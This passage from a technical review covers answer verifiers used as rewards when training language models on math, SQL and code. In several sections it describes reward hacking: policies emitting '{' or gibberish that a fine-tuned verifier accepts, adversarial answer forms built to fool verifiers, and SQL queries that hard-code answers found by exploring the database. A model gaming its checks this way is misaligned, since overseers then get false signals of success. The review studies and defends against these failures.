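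In a larger study, Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times and checked the boxed answers with Prime Verifier, another rule-based program. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers. Two language models then checked the rejected answers, and both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of these by hand and agreed with the models on all but one.

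The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers. Wrongly rejected answers probably make up 10% or somewhat more of all correct answers, in line with Huang and colleagues' results. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, such as "odd" compared with "any odd number of participants", followed by formatting. Cleaning up whitespace would therefore help, but it would not fix the largest group of errors.

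### Asking a model after a rule rejects

A language model can recognize that "odd" answers the question, but a small model used alone makes mistakes on easy cases. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Huang and colleagues tried accepted only 72% to 78% of correct answers, fewer than Math-Verify did. They therefore combined the two in a hybrid verifier. The rule-based program checks each answer first, and any answer it accepts counts as correct. If it rejects an answer, the model compares that answer with the reference and decides whether it is correct.

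The hybrid accepts an answer if either Math-Verify or the DeepSeek model accepts it, so it can't produce more false negatives than Math-Verify alone, or fewer false positives. On DeepscaleR, about 7% of the answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct. Out of 1,000 rejections, the DeepSeek model would recover about 35 of the 70 correct answers and wrongly accept about 15 others. The hybrid's recall on this dataset was 96.8%, up from 93.5%, and its precision was 98.6%, down from 99.5%.

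Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with different verifiers. The table gives the score of the best checkpoint from each run. Scores for the first two datasets are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and scores for WebInstruct are from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. General-verifier is a model that other researchers trained to compare answers, and the last column uses one that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. Both served as the second stage of a hybrid verifier.

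| Training data | Before training | Math-Verify only | With general-verifier | With their own fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

General-verifier improved the result by 2 to 4 points. The DeepSeek model without fine-tuning did equally well on DeepscaleR, scoring 57.3. The gain was largest on WebInstruct, where Math-Verify alone missed more than half of the correct answers. Training with the DeepSeek hybrid took 25.7% longer, partly because the DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

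Xu and colleagues reduce this overhead with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that outputs only "True" or "False" and adds about 6% to training time. It too checks only the answers that the rules reject. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for about half of the questions, compared with 35% for the larger models that Xu and colleagues used as annotators. Recovering correct answers that were wrongly rejected gives GRPO a signal on questions where it would otherwise have none.

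With TinyV, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for a version specialized in mathematics. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the three standard benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Prime Verifier was also known to wrongly reject answers to the training questions, so an ordinary dataset would probably show less benefit. However, Prime Verifier graded the three standard benchmarks and may have rejected some correct answers in forms that the policy had learned to use during training with TinyV, so the gains there may be understated.

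Re-checking also gives an estimate of the false negative rate, based on the share of rejections that the model overturns. Some methods use this estimate to correct the gradient for noise.

### When the policy finds what the model accepts

The last column of the table of training results shows the danger of adding a model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. On a fixed set of answers, it then recovered 62% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision also rose. But it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training steps on DeepscaleR, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. On WebInstruct, even the best checkpoint scored lower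 than the untrained model.

The rule-based first stage gave no protection. Math-Verify rejects "{", but in a hybrid, rejection just passes the answer on to the model.

Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of answer designed to be wrongly accepted. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 78% of one kind, which added an explanation to the answer. Fine-tuning had made their own verifier easier to trick, raising the share of answers with a misleading opening phrase that it accepted from 22% to 35%. Larger models tended to do better, but not reliably.

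The main kinds of trick fooled the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a family of verifiers from Chen and colleagues, about 1% of the time or less. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and Huang and colleagues think this helps because a trick could steer that reasoning. They also used it as the second stage of verification in a training run. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.3% with Math-Verify alone. This supports choosing verifiers that answer directly, although the evidence is one run and a benchmark of 30 problems.

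The unmodified DeepSeek model accepted empty symbols 24% of the time, yet the policy never exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to discover the exploit. If so, the same verifier could fail with a stronger policy.

### Why a much better classifier helped so little

On Chen and colleagues' test set, Math-Verify was right 65.9% of the time and the xVerify models about 97%. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

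Much of the 31-point gap comes from the test set's multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions, which Math-Verify was not designed for. On the mathematical questions alone, Math-Verify scored 86.7%, against 95% to 97% for xVerify. The test set also contains many unusual answers, because Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write three to five equivalent versions of each reference answer and added them to the data. Training, by contrast, moves a policy toward forms that earn the reward. Once the policy boxes its answers and writes them in the expected way, the two verifiers should agree on most rollouts.

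GRPO can also learn despite some of the remaining errors. If five of eight rollouts are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects one, the update makes that one less likely but still reinforces the other four. A wrong rejection does the most harm when it removes the only correct rollout in a group. These explanations are plausible but untested. They fit the results with TinyV, which helped most on questions chosen because rule-based checks fail on them.

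### A matching answer from faulty reasoning

These verifiers compare only the final answer, so they would all reward a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. Better equivalence checking can't fix this, because the answer does equal the reference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that TinyV has the same limitation. Rewarding bad reasoning is a greater risk in mathematics than in grid puzzles, because short answers are easier to get right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and many other problems have answers like 0, 1 or 2.

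Checking a proof's reasoning requires a different kind of verifier and a stricter rule for combining verdicts than checking a final answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) grades whole proofs by having a trained language model read each one eight times independently. A proof passes only if the model accepts it every time, because errors in hard proofs are often subtle enough that the model catches them on only some readings. If each reading had an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, eight readings would catch it 94% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof, eight readings would reject about a third of valid proofs. A hybrid answer checker, by contrast, needs only one of its two parts to accept an answer, which makes sense when the main problem is that correct answers are rejected for unfamiliar notation.

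## Database queries: same result or same meaning

The result of a database query can change whenever the data change, whereas a mathematical answer such as 600/7 has a fixed value. Two queries that return the same result on the current data can therefore return different results once the data change.

In a text-to-SQL task, the policy receives a question in ordinary language and the database's schema, which lists the tables and their columns. It has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. The reference is normally a query written by a human annotator. The two best-known collections of tasks are Spider and BIRD. According to *ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025), BIRD has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases. Many BIRD questions come with a note of external knowledge, for example that "sodium-free" means sodium = 0.

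### Four definitions of a correct query

| A query is correct if it has | How the verifier checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the same text as the reference | compares the two strings | rejects correct queries written differently |
| the same result on one database | runs both queries and compares the results | accepts wrong queries that match by luck |
| the same result on several databases | does this on each database | accepts wrong queries if no database exposes the bug |
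| the same result on every database up to a certain size | searches for a small database on which the results differ | misses bugs that need more rows, and sometimes cannot decide |

Text comparison rejects a query that has `18 <= age` where the reference has `age >= 18`. A softer version gives partial credit for similar text. In one reward from *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur, 2025), a language model counts the changes between the query and the reference, and a query with x changes earns 1/(x + 1). This needs no database, but it can score a wrong query above a correct one. A query that filters for more than 10 likes instead of more than 1,000 is one change away from the reference and earns 0.5, while a correct query nine changes away earns 0.1.

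Most RLVR projects use the second definition, known as execution match.

Ideally, a checker would prove that two queries agree on every possible database, but no program can decide this for all pairs. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. A database is a finite structure, and SQL can express any such statement as a query that returns a row if the statement holds and nothing otherwise. An algorithm for full equivalence could compare this query with one that always returns nothing, and so decide whether any finite structure makes the statement true, which Trakhtenbrot proved impossible. A program can still search through larger and larger databases and will eventually find a difference if one exists, but the search never ends if the queries are equivalent.

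### Comparing two results

Even with a single database, the verifier needs a rule for comparing two tables of results. For example, if the question asks for the cities where a company has customers, the reference query might return Lima and Oslo, in that order.

| Policy's result | As a set | As a multiset | As a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, Oslo | match | match | match |
| Oslo, Lima | match | match | no match |
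| Lima, Lima, Oslo | match | no match | no match |

Query results can be compared as sets, which ignore order and repetition, as multisets, which ignore only order, or as lists, which ignore neither. BIRD's standard rule compares sets, so it accepts queries that leave out a necessary DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, tested 203 such queries. Set comparison accepted all of them. Multiset comparison accepted 28.6%, because the data in those cases happened to contain no duplicates.

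List comparison, the strictest rule, is right for a question that asks for products in descending order of sales, but it would reject correct answers to the question about cities. A rule can also be too strict about column order. If a question asks for names and ages, a query that returns ages first is usually just as good, but BIRD's rule rejects it.

Ties are harder to grade because the reference query is often wrong. To answer "Name the movies with the most ratings", an annotator may sort the movies and keep only the first row. If two movies tie, the reference returns only one of them, and a query that correctly returns both is marked wrong. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) rewrote such references to return every tied row.

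Zhu and Choi also found questions that ask for any two papers by an author and so have several right answers. They changed the reference to return all the author's papers and had the verifier check that the policy's result contains exactly two of them.

*DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rows and columns of query results with a method called robust execution match. If the reference query contains ORDER BY, SQL's sorting command, the rows must be in the same order. Otherwise, the program pairs the rows that agree best. It matches columns by name or, if the names differ, by content. Extra rows or columns lower the similarity score, and only a perfect score counts as a match.

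Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each rule as the reward. Training with robust match raised accuracy on BIRD's development set from 63.7% to 66.7% when scored by the robust rule, and from 69.2% to 69.6% when scored by the standard one. The model trained with the standard rule did poorly on questions that need DISTINCT or ORDER BY, where that rule cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones. But robust match can require an order that the question doesn't specify. A reference query for "the five cheapest products" needs ORDER BY to find them, so the verifier will require the results to be in that order too.

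### Right by luck

No comparison rule helps when a wrong query returns exactly the right result. Rai and colleagues give an example from an agent they trained on synthetic retail data. The question was how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, but the agent counted orders. Every buyer in the database had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the agent received the full reward. A resampled copy of the database had 12 buyers, two of whom had placed five orders between them, so the agent's query returned 15 instead of 12.

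*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a BIRD query that finds the slowest lap by sorting times stored as text. The method works until a lap takes ten minutes or more, because "11:00.365" comes before "2:05.000" in text order. The original data did not expose the bug, so Jin and Zhu added a lap that did.

A buggy query is more likely to pass when the question involves few rows. In Rai and colleagues' synthetic databases, 29.2% of buggy queries passed with 50 customers and 0.8% with 500. Real databases are often larger, but a question about one city in one year may use only a few of their rows.

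Running the query on several databases catches many of these bugs. Spider has a test suite of extra databases, and test-suite accuracy requires the right result on all of them. Rai and colleagues regraded the answers of eight published systems. Of the answers that were right on the original database, between 8.1% and 14.9% failed on at least one other. Ties and ambiguous references explain some of these failures, so the true share of lucky answers is lower than these figures.

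### An audit with altered databases

Rai and colleagues moved this check into the training reward. Their verifier runs the policy's final query on the original database and on two or three hidden copies, which they call counterfactual databases. A program makes each copy by changing the rows the question is about.

Some changes to the database alter the correct answer, for example by adding new customers. These catch a policy that explores the database, finds that the answer is 10, and submits a query that just returns 10. Other changes keep the answer the same but expose a particular bug. If an existing customer places a second order, there are still 10 customers but now 11 orders, so a query that counts orders instead of customers returns the wrong answer.

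Before training, Rai and colleagues tested the verifier on 1,302 synthetic questions, using 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 queries with realistic bugs and 2,839 constructed hacks. The hacks returned a fixed answer, returned no rows, or listed the ID numbers of the rows that gave the right answer in the original database. The table shows percentages. The random copies were chosen without reference to the bugs, and the selected copies were chosen to catch them.

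| Verifier | Buggy queries accepted | Hacks accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set match, original database | 37.5 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Multiset match, original database | 29.5 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Set match, with random copies | 27.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Multiset match, with random copies | 16.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Multiset match, with selected copies | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The stricter comparison and the extra databases each cut the share of buggy queries wrongly accepted by about 10 percentage points, so neither replaces the other. Only the extra databases stopped the hacks. Checking against a single larger database with 150 customers accepted only 7.8% of the buggy queries, but it still accepted every hard-coded answer and every list of IDs, because the policy can explore a single database however large it is.

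The 54.1% depends on the mix of hacks, because all the fixed answers and ID lists passed on the original database and none of the empty results did. On random copies, the only hacks that passed were 54 of the 235 ID lists, where the copy had kept the same IDs. Most of the buggy queries that passed had bugs that the random copy did not trigger. The 1.5% for selected copies is optimistic, because Rai and colleagues knew the bugs when they chose those copies. Copies from a second generator, which was not built around these bugs, did about as well as the random ones, with 17.2% of buggy queries and 2.3% of hacks passing.

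The zeros in the last column are partly a result of selection, because Rai and colleagues kept only questions whose reference query agreed with its paraphrases on every copy of the database. Even without this selection, extra databases should in principle cause few false negatives, because equivalent queries agree on any data. But if a copy breaks a business rule, for example by giving a customer two birth dates, a query that sensibly relied on that rule would fail.

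### Why the agent did not improve

Rai and colleagues then trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either the ordinary reward or the counterfactual one. During training, the counterfactual reward was proportional to the share of copies matched, provided the result on the original database was right. They ran each version three times and counted a test answer as correct only if it was right on the original database and four new copies.

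The model scored 9.4% before training. After training, it averaged 11.7% with the ordinary reward and 8.4% with the counterfactual one. The counterfactual reward did 3.7 points worse than the ordinary one in the first run, 1.2 better in the second and 7.2 worse in the third, so with only one run per reward, either could have looked better. The 95% interval for the difference across runs goes from 13.7 points worse to 7.3 better, so the experiment does not show that the better verifier did harm.

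The counterfactual reward probably produced no gain over the ordinary reward because the two rarely differed. Between 84% and 88% of training rollouts returned the right result on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of those did so by luck, so the rewards disagreed on about 5% to 7% of all rollouts. In most groups, every rollout also received the same reward, which left no training signal. In one run, the counterfactual reward gave a signal in 28 of 240 groups, and the ordinary reward would have done so in 26.

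In one run with the ordinary reward, lucky answers also fell from 10.7% to 5.9% of accepted rollouts. A habit like counting orders instead of customers is rewarded only on questions where the two counts happen to match. If it fails on enough other questions, training with the ordinary reward will discourage it anyway.

To test the opposite case, Rai and colleagues trained on 36 hard questions for which 89% of the starting model's accepted answers were lucky. Under the ordinary reward, the share of lucky rollouts rose from 58.8% to 72.9%, which shows that training can exploit these false positives. Under the strict counterfactual reward, which requires a match on every copy, the share stayed at about 53%. Test accuracy still did not improve. It was 6.3% with the counterfactual reward and 7.1% with the ordinary one, in a single run of each. The training set may have been too narrow, and nearly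 two thirds of the test questions involved outdated records, which no training question in the main experiment had covered.

On Spider, the counterfactual reward led to a higher average test-suite accuracy (29.3% against 27.8%), but this difference is also within the variation between runs. Although the benefit is uncertain, the extra databases add only about a millisecond of computing time per rollout.

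### Searching every small database

Hidden copies catch only the bugs that they happen to expose. VeriEQL, a program that He, Zhao and colleagues (2024) present in *VeriEQL*, instead considers every database up to a chosen size. It works as follows:

1. It represents each table as a fixed number of rows with unknown values, any of which may be absent.
2. It writes the database's declared rules as logical formulas, for example that no two customers share an ID.
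3. It writes formulas for the result of each query, one operation at a time.
4. It asks a constraint solver to find values that obey the rules but make the two results differ.

If the solver finds such values, they form a small database that proves the queries are not equivalent. If it proves that none exist, the queries agree on every database up to that size. In an example from He et al., two queries recommend web pages that a user's friends like, and they differ only in how they join two tables. The solver finds a database in which the user has no friends, where one query correctly returns nothing and the other returns empty recommendations.

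VeriEQL gave a definite answer for 77% of 24,455 query pairs. For the rest, it ran out of time or did not support some part of the SQL.

Zhu and Choi ran VeriEQL during 300 steps of training Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, with an ordinary execution reward. VeriEQL refuted an average of 32.8% of the queries that had received the reward, and this share did not fall as the model improved. It measures how many accepted queries were refuted, not the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong query. In one case, the reference query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the policy's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained one item.

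This share is much higher than the 5% to 8% of lucky answers in Rai and colleagues' training runs, but the tasks, models and tests were all different. VeriEQL may use any database that obeys the declared rules, including ones that could never occur in practice. If every order in a business has exactly one customer but the schema doesn't declare that rule, VeriEQL can refute a query that would always work. Rai and colleagues designed their copies to keep such rules.

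VeriEQL can also miss errors. Zhu and Choi allowed only two rows per table to keep the search manageable. Two rows are enough to distinguish customers from orders, since one customer can have two orders. But a query for customers with more than ten orders and a query for customers with more than a thousand both return nothing on any database that small, so VeriEQL would find them equivalent.

Because the checker is imperfect, Zhu and Choi reduce the reward for a refuted query instead of withholding it:

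- 0 if the result differs from the reference's on the task's database
- 1 if the results match and VeriEQL either confirms equivalence or cannot decide
- 1 − β if the results match but VeriEQL refutes equivalence

β is 0.2, so a refuted query receives a reward of 0.8. Counting "cannot decide" as a pass avoids penalizing correct queries that use unsupported SQL, but it also lets wrong queries through.

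The effect of the penalty depends on the rest of the group. Suppose four of eight rollouts return the wrong result, VeriEQL refutes two, and two earn the full reward. Under GRPO's formula, the refuted rollouts get an advantage of +0.77 and the fully rewarded ones +1.21, so training still reinforces the refuted queries, but less strongly. If all eight results match and VeriEQL refutes four, the refuted rollouts get −1 and the others +1, whereas the ordinary reward would give no signal. Zhu and Choi used a variant of GRPO that limits updates differently but makes the same comparison within a group.

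They also found that 8 of 33 wrong answers in a pilot ignored the external knowledge notes, for example by treating up to 5 units of sodium as sodium-free. They therefore required the policy to turn each note into a requirement for the query and to check the final query against it. Leaving out either step lowers the reward by 0.1. A program looks only for the required text, so it does not verify that the policy checked anything properly. In a second pilot, however, only 1 of 23 wrong answers ignored the notes.

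### When the reference is wrong

If the reference query is wrong, even a perfect equivalence checker would reject correct queries and accept ones that repeat the error. Jin and Zhu found errors in 263 of the 498 tasks (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a commonly used part of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of the 121 tasks (62.8%) with public reference queries in the August 2025 version of Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark. An AI agent flagged suspicious tasks, and human experts made the final decisions.

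The most common errors came from misunderstanding the data. In one database, a table of schools also contained school districts, and the reference queries did not exclude them. Other errors involved general knowledge, such as treating K-12, which includes kindergarten, as grades 1 to 12. In Spider 2.0-Snow, one query swapped latitude and longitude. About 30% of the faulty BIRD tasks had ambiguous questions, so a task could count as faulty even when its reference query reflected a reasonable reading of the question.

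Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD tasks, 48 of which needed changes, and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. In 12 tasks, CHESS went from wrong to right when only the reference query changed, and nearly all of its answers there matched the corrected reference, so the old verdicts were false negatives. Another system fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had received credit for leaving out DISTINCT in the same places as the annotators. The systems' rankings on the original sample had a correlation of 0.85 with their rankings on the full development set, but only 0.32 with their rankings on the corrected sample. With 100 tasks, small differences in rank mean little, but a 19-point gain is hard to explain by chance.

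Training data have the same problem. Zhu and Choi had experts check about 2,500 tasks sampled from BIRD's training set, and 61.1% contained at least one error. The reference query was wrong in 52.1%, the question in 26.2% and the external knowledge in 18.2%. When an AI reviewer reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. Human checking was also difficult, and 16.2% of the first corrections failed a second expert's review. The corrected collection is called BIRD-Platinum.

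A reference query that returns no rows is easy to exploit, because a policy can earn the full reward with any query that returns nothing. Zhu and Choi changed such tasks to have nonempty answers. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*. These tasks and those with queries that took more than five seconds together numbered about 1,400 in BIRD and 1,700 in Spider.

Other errors train the policy to make the same mistakes. Many BIRD reference queries count rows where they should count distinct people. After training on the uncorrected tasks, one model used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it.

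Zhu and Choi tested Kimi-K2.6 on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. One corrects only the reference queries and keeps the original questions and notes, and the other corrects everything. The table gives approximate accuracy in percent, calculated from the final scores and gains they report. The full reward includes the VeriEQL penalty and the penalty for skipping the external knowledge.

| Training | Only queries corrected | Everything corrected |
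|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 85 |
| Original BIRD, full reward | 74 | 80 |
| BIRD-Platinum, execution match only | 89 | 90 |
| BIRD-Platinum, full reward | 91 | 94 |

Training on the original BIRD tasks left the model worse than it was before training, even with a stricter reward and 3.8 times as many tasks as in the corrected set. Correcting the references improved the model more than the stricter reward did. The stricter reward added 3 or 4 points, but the experiment does not show how much of that came from VeriEQL, because Zhu and Choi introduced both penalties at the same time.

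The final model scored 91.4% and 93.8% on the two test sets, while the best of the earlier systems tested scored 82.9% and 88.2%. A vote among 16 answers raised the model's score on the first set to 93.0%. Zhu and Choi compare these results with a human score of 92.96% and conclude that the model has reached human level. The human score comes from BIRD's separate test set, so it is only a rough guide to how people would do on the corrected tasks. The model's scores also rely on set comparison on a single database, the kind of check that had accepted many refuted queries during training.

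Zhu and Choi examined 64 of the remaining failures and judged that in 44 (69%) the model had given a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question. For "Fresno schools", for instance, the reference query selected schools in Fresno County, while the model's query selected schools in the city of Fresno. The two queries are not equivalent, and no equivalence checker can determine which one the user wanted.

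### Plain and composite rewards

Execution match gives no credit for a nearly correct query, so some developers combine it with other scores. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula used by Reasoning-SQL, a 2025 system. The formula adds weighted scores for a correct result, the right tables and columns, text overlap with the reference, valid syntax and a judge's opinion.

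Yao and colleagues argue for a much simpler reward. A query earns 1 if it returns the same result as the reference query, 0.1 if it runs but returns a different result, and 0 otherwise. They say more detailed rewards led to "lazy" behavior, in which models pursued easy partial rewards instead of correct answers.

Dai and colleagues' reward shows how this could happen. It has five parts, and a perfect query earns 12 points. A query that returns the wrong result can earn almost 8 if it runs, uses the right tables and columns, follows the format and comes after several exploratory queries. As with partial credit for grids, when no rollout is correct, these other parts determine which ones GRPO reinforces. The simple reward's 0.1 for running has the same weakness, but every correct query must at least run.

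Published scores are higher for models trained with the simple reward. Chen and colleagues list Yao and colleagues' 7- and 14-billion-parameter models at 68.9% and 70.1% on BIRD's development set, compared with 64.0% and 65.3% for Reasoning-SQL models of the same sizes. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that Yao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model led the single-model category of the BIRD leaderboard when it came out, with 71.83% on the test set. But the systems also differed in training data, starting models and prompts. Yao and colleagues found that a better prompt alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 67.9% to 70.5%. They report no scores for the detailed rewards they tried, so the evidence against composite rewards is fairly weak.

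Nair and colleagues make the case for adding something to execution match. They define a reward's sensitivity to a type of error as the difference between the average reward of queries with the error and those without it:

sensitivity = |average reward with the error − average reward without it|

If the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error have the same average advantage as the rest, so training has no systematic tendency to remove it. The paper calls this reward blindness. The error may still become rarer if it tends to occur with mistakes that lower the reward.

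A query that counts female students might also join a table of courses that it does not need. If the count stays the same, execution match still gives the full reward. But a query that searches for "Female" where the database has "F" gets no reward, even if the rest of the query is right.

Nair and colleagues illustrated the effect by simulating a simple policy, not a language model, that made two types of error. Errors in joining tables started at 20%. When these errors never changed the result, execution match left their rate at 20% after 2,000 steps, while errors in filtering rows, which usually changed the result, fell to 0.4%. When 30% of the joining errors changed the result, their rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps. A reward that also penalized detected errors lowered it to 2.1%, or 3.3% with unreliable detectors.

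Whether these undetected errors matter depends on their type. An unneeded join that never changes the result only makes the query slower, so a designer who cares only about correct answers can ignore it. VeriEQL would also accept the query, because it is equivalent to the one without the join. But Nair and colleagues also include queries that use the wrong column when it happens to hold the right value. Testing on more databases could expose these errors without any new reward terms.

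For errors that do need a separate penalty, Nair and colleagues propose automatic checks for problems such as unneeded joins and filters that match no rows. Checks that use only the database take about 30 milliseconds per query and detect roughly 45% to 60% of errors in meaning. These checks are often wrong, so execution match should carry at least half of the total weight. A query with the right result then earns at least 0.5 even if every check raises a false alarm, and a query with the wrong result earns at most 0.5 even if it passes them all. A wrong result therefore cannot score higher than a right one, which avoids the main danger of composite rewards. Nair and colleagues have not tested the proposal by training a language model.

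## Programs: correct as far as the tests go

The reference for a program is a test suite, which lists inputs and their expected outputs. The verifier runs the policy's code on each input and compares the result with the expected output. Most programs can receive far more inputs than any suite could list, so passing every test does not prove that a program is correct.

### Running the code

The verifier extracts the code from the policy's answer and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do little damage. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes two kinds of test. One calls a function with given arguments and checks the value it returns. The other, common in programming competitions, feeds text to a whole program and checks what it prints. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

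The sandbox also enforces limits. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), it caps processor time, memory and file size, and the operating system stops any program that exceeds them. Sandbox failures can also cause wrong verdicts, as happened with an early setup described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) that could crash while running tests in parallel.

Comparing program outputs raises the same difficulties as comparing mathematical answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) allows for small differences in formatting and rounding. Some programming problems also have several correct outputs, as grid puzzles do. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected 26,600 competition problems in *HARDTESTGEN* and found that 25.4% needed their own comparison function.

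A time limit stops endless loops and also tests whether the algorithm is efficient. In an example from He and colleagues, a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A slow program walks each path separately. It is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but it would take about 5 billion steps on a tree of 100,000 nodes in one long chain, so only a test with such a tree exposes the problem.

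Tight time limits also make the verdict depend on the machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares two environments running the same programs. With a limit of 10 seconds the verdicts were similar, but with a limit of 0.1 seconds many more programs passed in the faster environment.

### A bug that three tests miss

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the policy writes this function:

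```
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The function sorts the list and takes the second number from the end. The suite contains the first three tests below but not the fourth.

| Input | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 1, 4] | 4 | 4 |
| [10, 20] | 10 | 10 |
| [7, 7, 3] | 3 | 7 |

Two common rules turn test results into a reward. The all-pass rule gives 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate rule gives the share of tests passed. With three tests, the function earns 1 under both rules, so neither makes up for a missing test. With the fourth test added, it earns 0 under the all-pass rule and 0.75 under the pass-rate rule.

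Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one correct program, three with this bug and four that crash. Under the all-pass rule, GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. Under the pass-rate rule, the correct program gets +1.44, the buggy ones +0.83 and the crashing ones −0.98, so training makes the bug more likely even though the group contains a correct program. The pass-rate rule works better when no program in the group is correct, because the all-pass rule then gives no signal.

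*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules in otherwise identical training runs of 768 steps. The runs used GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-pass | One attempt, pass-rate | 16 attempts, all-pass | 16 attempts, pass-rate |
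|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first pair of runs, the pass-rate rule was clearly ahead early in training but later lost its lead. With 16 attempts, the all-pass rule finished about two points ahead in every comparison. Switching from the pass-rate rule to the all-pass rule after 256 steps made no real difference, and neither did giving harder tests more weight.

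Li and colleagues think the trouble is that a program can pass many tests without being close to correct. In one of their problems, the program must replace each entry of a matrix with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the entries together and then divides by each one. It passes 84% of the tests but runs out of time when the numbers get too large. Another program takes a better approach but passes fewer tests because of a small bug.

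To see how common this is, they took 392 tasks where no rollout in the group was correct and had DeepSeek-R1 compare each program with a working solution. In 57.4% of these tasks, a program with the wrong approach got a positive advantage while one that needed only a small fix got a negative one. The exact share is uncertain because a model assigned the labels, but such conflicts would explain why the extra signal helps so little.

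### More tests and lower scores

Adding the fourth test changes the verdict on `second_largest`, though the function and the task stay the same. A test suite checks only a sample of the behavior a specification requires, so a small suite misses bugs. The EvalPlus project showed this in 2023 with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the project expanded the tests 80-fold and that models' scores fell by up to 28.9%.

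EvalPlus did the same for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, adding about 105 tests per problem to the original three or so. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used the two suites to measure how weak tests affect training. A suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out as randomly flipped verdicts can.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests for the reward and five used the extra tests, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then scored all the runs with the extra tests on 292 other problems, using a main analysis chosen in advance.

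Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On the held-out problems, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The weaker original tests therefore made training look more successful than it was but did little measurable harm to the model.

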